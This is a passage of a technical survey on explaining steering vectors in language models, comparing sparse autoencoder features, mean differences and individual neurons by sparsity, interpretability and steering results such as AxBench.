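| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The first column reflects the encoder's constants b, so it doesn't explain corrigibility. Ordinary activations have a strongly negative component along feature 4888, whatever the text is about, and the encoder adds a large positive constant to cancel it. Subtracting one activation from another removes this shared component, but the encoder still adds the constant. Making v longer doesn't help, because it doesn't restore the shared component.

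The other reason is that explaining a difference requires negative weights. Of the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2 per cent were more active on the prompts with the non-corrigible answer. Steering towards corrigibility should reduce these features, but σ turns every negative number into zero, so they do not appear in the explanation.

A negative weight can also appear as a positive weight on the wrong feature. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the non-corrigible prompts and inactive on the others. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either, but its direction is nearly opposite to that of feature 14004 (cosine −0.82), so moving one unit against feature 14004 moves about 0.82 units along feature 3517. The encoder gave feature 14004 a zero and feature 3517 a positive number, so a reader would conclude that corrigible answers contain more of feature 3517, even though it was rarely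 active on them.

Judging an explanation by its length makes this failure easy to miss. Keeping only the five largest entries in the encoder's output gives a short list of labelled features that has almost nothing to do with the behaviour.

### Comparing two collections of text

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the activations first and subtracting afterwards, which they left for later work. The encoder then only receives the kind of input it was trained on, and the differences can have either sign. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) uses this order to compare two collections of text, one that shows a behaviour and one that is neutral. For each feature i, it computes

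Δᵢ = (average of fᵢ on the first collection) − (average of fᵢ on the second),

and builds a steering vector from the directions of the k features with the largest Δᵢ.

This method is the shortened mean difference with learned features in place of words. In Kulinski and Inouye's comparison of online comments, "man", "men", "male" and "males" were four of the ten entries on the mean difference list. A single feature that responds to mentions of men could replace all four, which would shorten the explanation and probably make it clearer.

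Because the decoder is linear, adding up all the directions, each weighted by its Δᵢ, gives exactly the difference between the average reconstructions of the two collections. If the autoencoder reproduces activations well, that sum is close to v. Any error when only k features are kept then comes from dropping the others, apart from the autoencoder's own errors.

But Δ usually has many nonzero entries, even though each activation uses few features. If 10 features are active on each token, a text of 1,000 tokens can involve up to 10,000 of them. As with the sparse optimal transport maps, sparsity for each point doesn't imply sparsity for the group. The analyst still has to shorten the list, and *Right Token, Right Time* does this by keeping the features with the largest values of Δᵢ, not the largest absolute values. This drops features that are more common in the neutral texts, which made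 up about half of the active features in the corrigibility experiment.

The ranking also depends on how one measures activity. Suppose one feature is active on 1 per cent of the tokens in the first collection, with a value of 50, and another is active on half of the tokens, with a value of 1. If neither is active in the second collection, both have a Δᵢ of 0.5, although the second feature is active fifty times as often. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes earlier methods that rank features by differences in frequency, or by frequency and strength together. Each method gives a list of the same length, but the features on it may differ.

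### What one feature does to the text

AxBench allows a comparison between a 1-sparse translation in an autoencoder's features and the unrestricted mean difference. Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. They steered the model toward each concept while it followed ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

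The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response with a zero on any of them scores zero. Any other response scores between 1, for one point on each, and 2. The average score therefore shows roughly what share of the responses scored above zero on all three. An average of 0.2, for example, means that between 10 and 20 per cent did.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher value than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The averages over the four layers were:

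| Method | Detection | Steering score | Responses above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 45–89% |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 31–62% |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 | 12–24% |
| One feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 8–17% |
| One feature, chosen by examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 8–16% |

LoRA retrains a model by making a small addition to its weights. Prompting, which asks the model in words to include the concept, did far better than any translation. Among the translations, restricting the change to one feature lowered the score by about a third. Besides its length, the mean difference had the advantage of coming from 144 labelled examples of each concept, while the feature chosen by label used no labelled examples.

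The last row of the table removes this advantage. Here Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the feature that best recognised the concept. Detection improved greatly, but steering became slightly worse. A feature's label describes when the feature is active, not how adding its direction changes the text. A reader can therefore fully understand a one-feature explanation and still be wrong about its effect.

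The strength α matters as much as the choice of feature. With every method, responses followed the instruction less well as α increased. In the earlier of the tested layers, the concept also began to fade once α became too large. Comparing the methods at a single strength would have been unfair, so Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other half to score the method.

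Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the autoencoder's low score was largely due to poor labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to tags by how well a feature's activity predicted the tag, kept the 50 best matches, and steered Gemma 2 9B with one feature at a time. In AxBench, LoRA had scored around 0.6 on this model and the autoencoder between 0.14 and 0.19. For several forums, the new steering score was about as high as LoRA's.

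Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, so this is unlikely to explain the improvement. Better labels and better features probably each explain part of it. When Jørgensen and Hansen used the old labels again, the features they had selected still steered better than random ones. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, perhaps because a tag is easier to understand than an automatic description. Because the features were selected, the result shows that one feature is enough for topics that have a well-matched feature, but not that one feature can capture most differences between texts.

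Their change is also not quite a translation. They set the feature to a fixed value α on every token, and the formula they use works out to

h + (α − fᵢ(h)) wᵢ.

Every activation moves in the same direction, but the distance depends on how active the feature already was. The change is therefore closer to GLOBE-CE, which scales a single direction by different amounts, than to a translation by a fixed vector, although the feature count is 1 in either case.

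Translations that each change only one feature can still differ greatly in their effects. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares features whose directions have many close neighbours in the dictionary with isolated ones. In its example, adding the crowded feature made the model cross a threshold for refusing requests at a much lower strength than adding the isolated feature. The paper's explanation is that steering is never perfectly targeted. If ten other directions each have a cosine of 0.5 with the chosen one, adding one unit of it also moves the activation half a unit along each of the ten. Later layers may then respond as if eleven features had changed, although the analyst changed only one.

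*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* adds features similar to the selected ones and reports better steering as a result. The explanation gets longer, but if the added features are near-copies of the first, a reader has hardly anything new to learn. Each one still adds as much to the feature count as a feature on an unrelated subject would.

### Sparse training and understandable features

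The number of features in an explanation is easy to confuse with the autoencoder's own sparsity, usually written L0, which is the average number of features active on a token. Researchers train for a low L0 partly because they expect sparser features to be easier to understand, so they also use sparsity as a proxy for interpretability when training the autoencoder.

Recent tests give this proxy little support for steering. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used 13 autoencoders for the same layer, with different L0 values, to steer a model away from jailbreaks, prompts that trick it into giving harmful answers. Neither L0 nor reconstruction accuracy consistently predicted how well the steering balanced safety against usefulness. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that very sparse autoencoders, with about 10 active features per token, steered about as well as less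 sparse ones. They contrast this with an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, in which the link between interpretable features and useful steering was strongest for autoencoders with a low L0. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, similarly found that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction does not reliably make an autoencoder more useful across a wider range of uses.

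Training for sparsity can even make a feature less interpretable. Suppose that the activation for the word "short" is the sum of two directions, one for words that start with S and one for the word itself. A dictionary with these two directions needs two active features to represent "short". If the second direction is replaced with the sum of both, the dictionary needs only one active feature and reproduces the activation just as well, so training favors this version. But the feature for words starting with S is now inactive on "short", and a reader who trusts its label will wrongly conclude that "short" doesn't start with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024), which studied it using the first letters of words.

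Absorption could distort a comparison of two collections. If the first contains more words starting with S, and the features for common ones such as "short" have absorbed the general "starts with S" feature, Δ will spread the difference over many single-word features. The general feature may then rank too low to be kept. A related problem, feature splitting, arises when researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same activations. One feature for a broad topic can divide into several for narrower topics, so the same difference between two groups can take one feature in a small autoencoder and six in a large one.

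Researchers usually check a feature's label by having a language model use it to predict where the feature will be active. The accuracy of the predictions is the feature's interpretability score. But a good score doesn't show that the feature is part of anything the model has learned to do. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The features often scored about as well as features from trained models. This can happen because a random network's activations still depend on which word it receives, and a feature for a single word is easy to label. A translation between two groups could therefore change only one feature, with a label that predicts its activity very accurately, and still reveal nothing about the model's own computation.

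### Counting in neurons

Learned dictionaries may add their own assumptions, so one alternative is to count in units the model already has, such as its neurons. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons called the MLP. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the residual stream.

Unlike the axes of the residual stream, neurons can't be replaced by rotated versions without changing what the network computes, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The simplest such function replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied to two neurons with values (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same values are (0, −1.41), and the function gives (0, 0), which is a different point in either set of axes. A meaningful count requires units that no analyst chose and that a person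 can understand individually. Neurons meet the first requirement.

For years, most researchers thought they couldn't count changed features inside language models. Anthropic (2023) introduced its work on sparse autoencoders by arguing that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still start from this view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, and add that a neuron's contribution depends on the context.

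In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence. From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative has two poles with one job each. Anyone reading a translation in neurons would therefore need a label for each sign of a neuron's activation.

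Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons that start with one meaning and extend to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing. This neuron seems to have a single meaning only if "diy" and "do it yourself" count as the same thing. Whether a list of ten neurons contains ten ideas depends on the same judgement.

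Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoid some of this difficulty by examining what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. Its inputs make it look like a mixture of unrelated subjects, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

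The AxBench results on detection and steering suggest that a neuron's output is more relevant than its input for an explanation that works by changing neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both their inputs and outputs and steered with the neurons' fixed vectors. This worked about as well as trained methods, without training or labelled examples.

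Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, test whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate enough to predict their behaviour. Given only a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, although using random text makes this fairly easy. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a replacement could repair. They conclude that most neurons have a single or dominant function, but that some mix several.

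### How many neurons a difference takes

An explanation might still involve far too many neurons for a person to follow. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons directly with autoencoder features and found them equally sparse. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects, which is fewer than the 250 genes in the retinal example but a lot for one rule of grammar.

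Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in another way. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in the specialised parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of those parts for each token. This raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The remaining 7.8 per cent of activations were therefore nearly enough to preserve the model's accuracy, but in a large model that small share can still be a very large number of activations.

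In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. This number rose in all four families of ordinary, undivided models, though only 1.4-fold in one of them. Larger models can therefore look simpler when one reports the share and more complicated when one reports the count. Furman and colleagues' benchmark defined sparsity as a fraction of the features changed, which could hide similar growth in the count.

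These totals are consistent with the 100 neurons for verb agreement. To predict a token well, a model needs many neurons to handle grammar, topic, style and much else. Two groups of texts may differ in only one of these respects, and an explanation has to cover only that difference. So none of the totals measures the length of a translation between two groups, and the figure for verb agreement comes from only one very regular behaviour.

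Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so an explanation of such a change would score badly on sparsity. But they also found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, and a reader might understand fifty neurons about the same city more easily than five about unrelated things.
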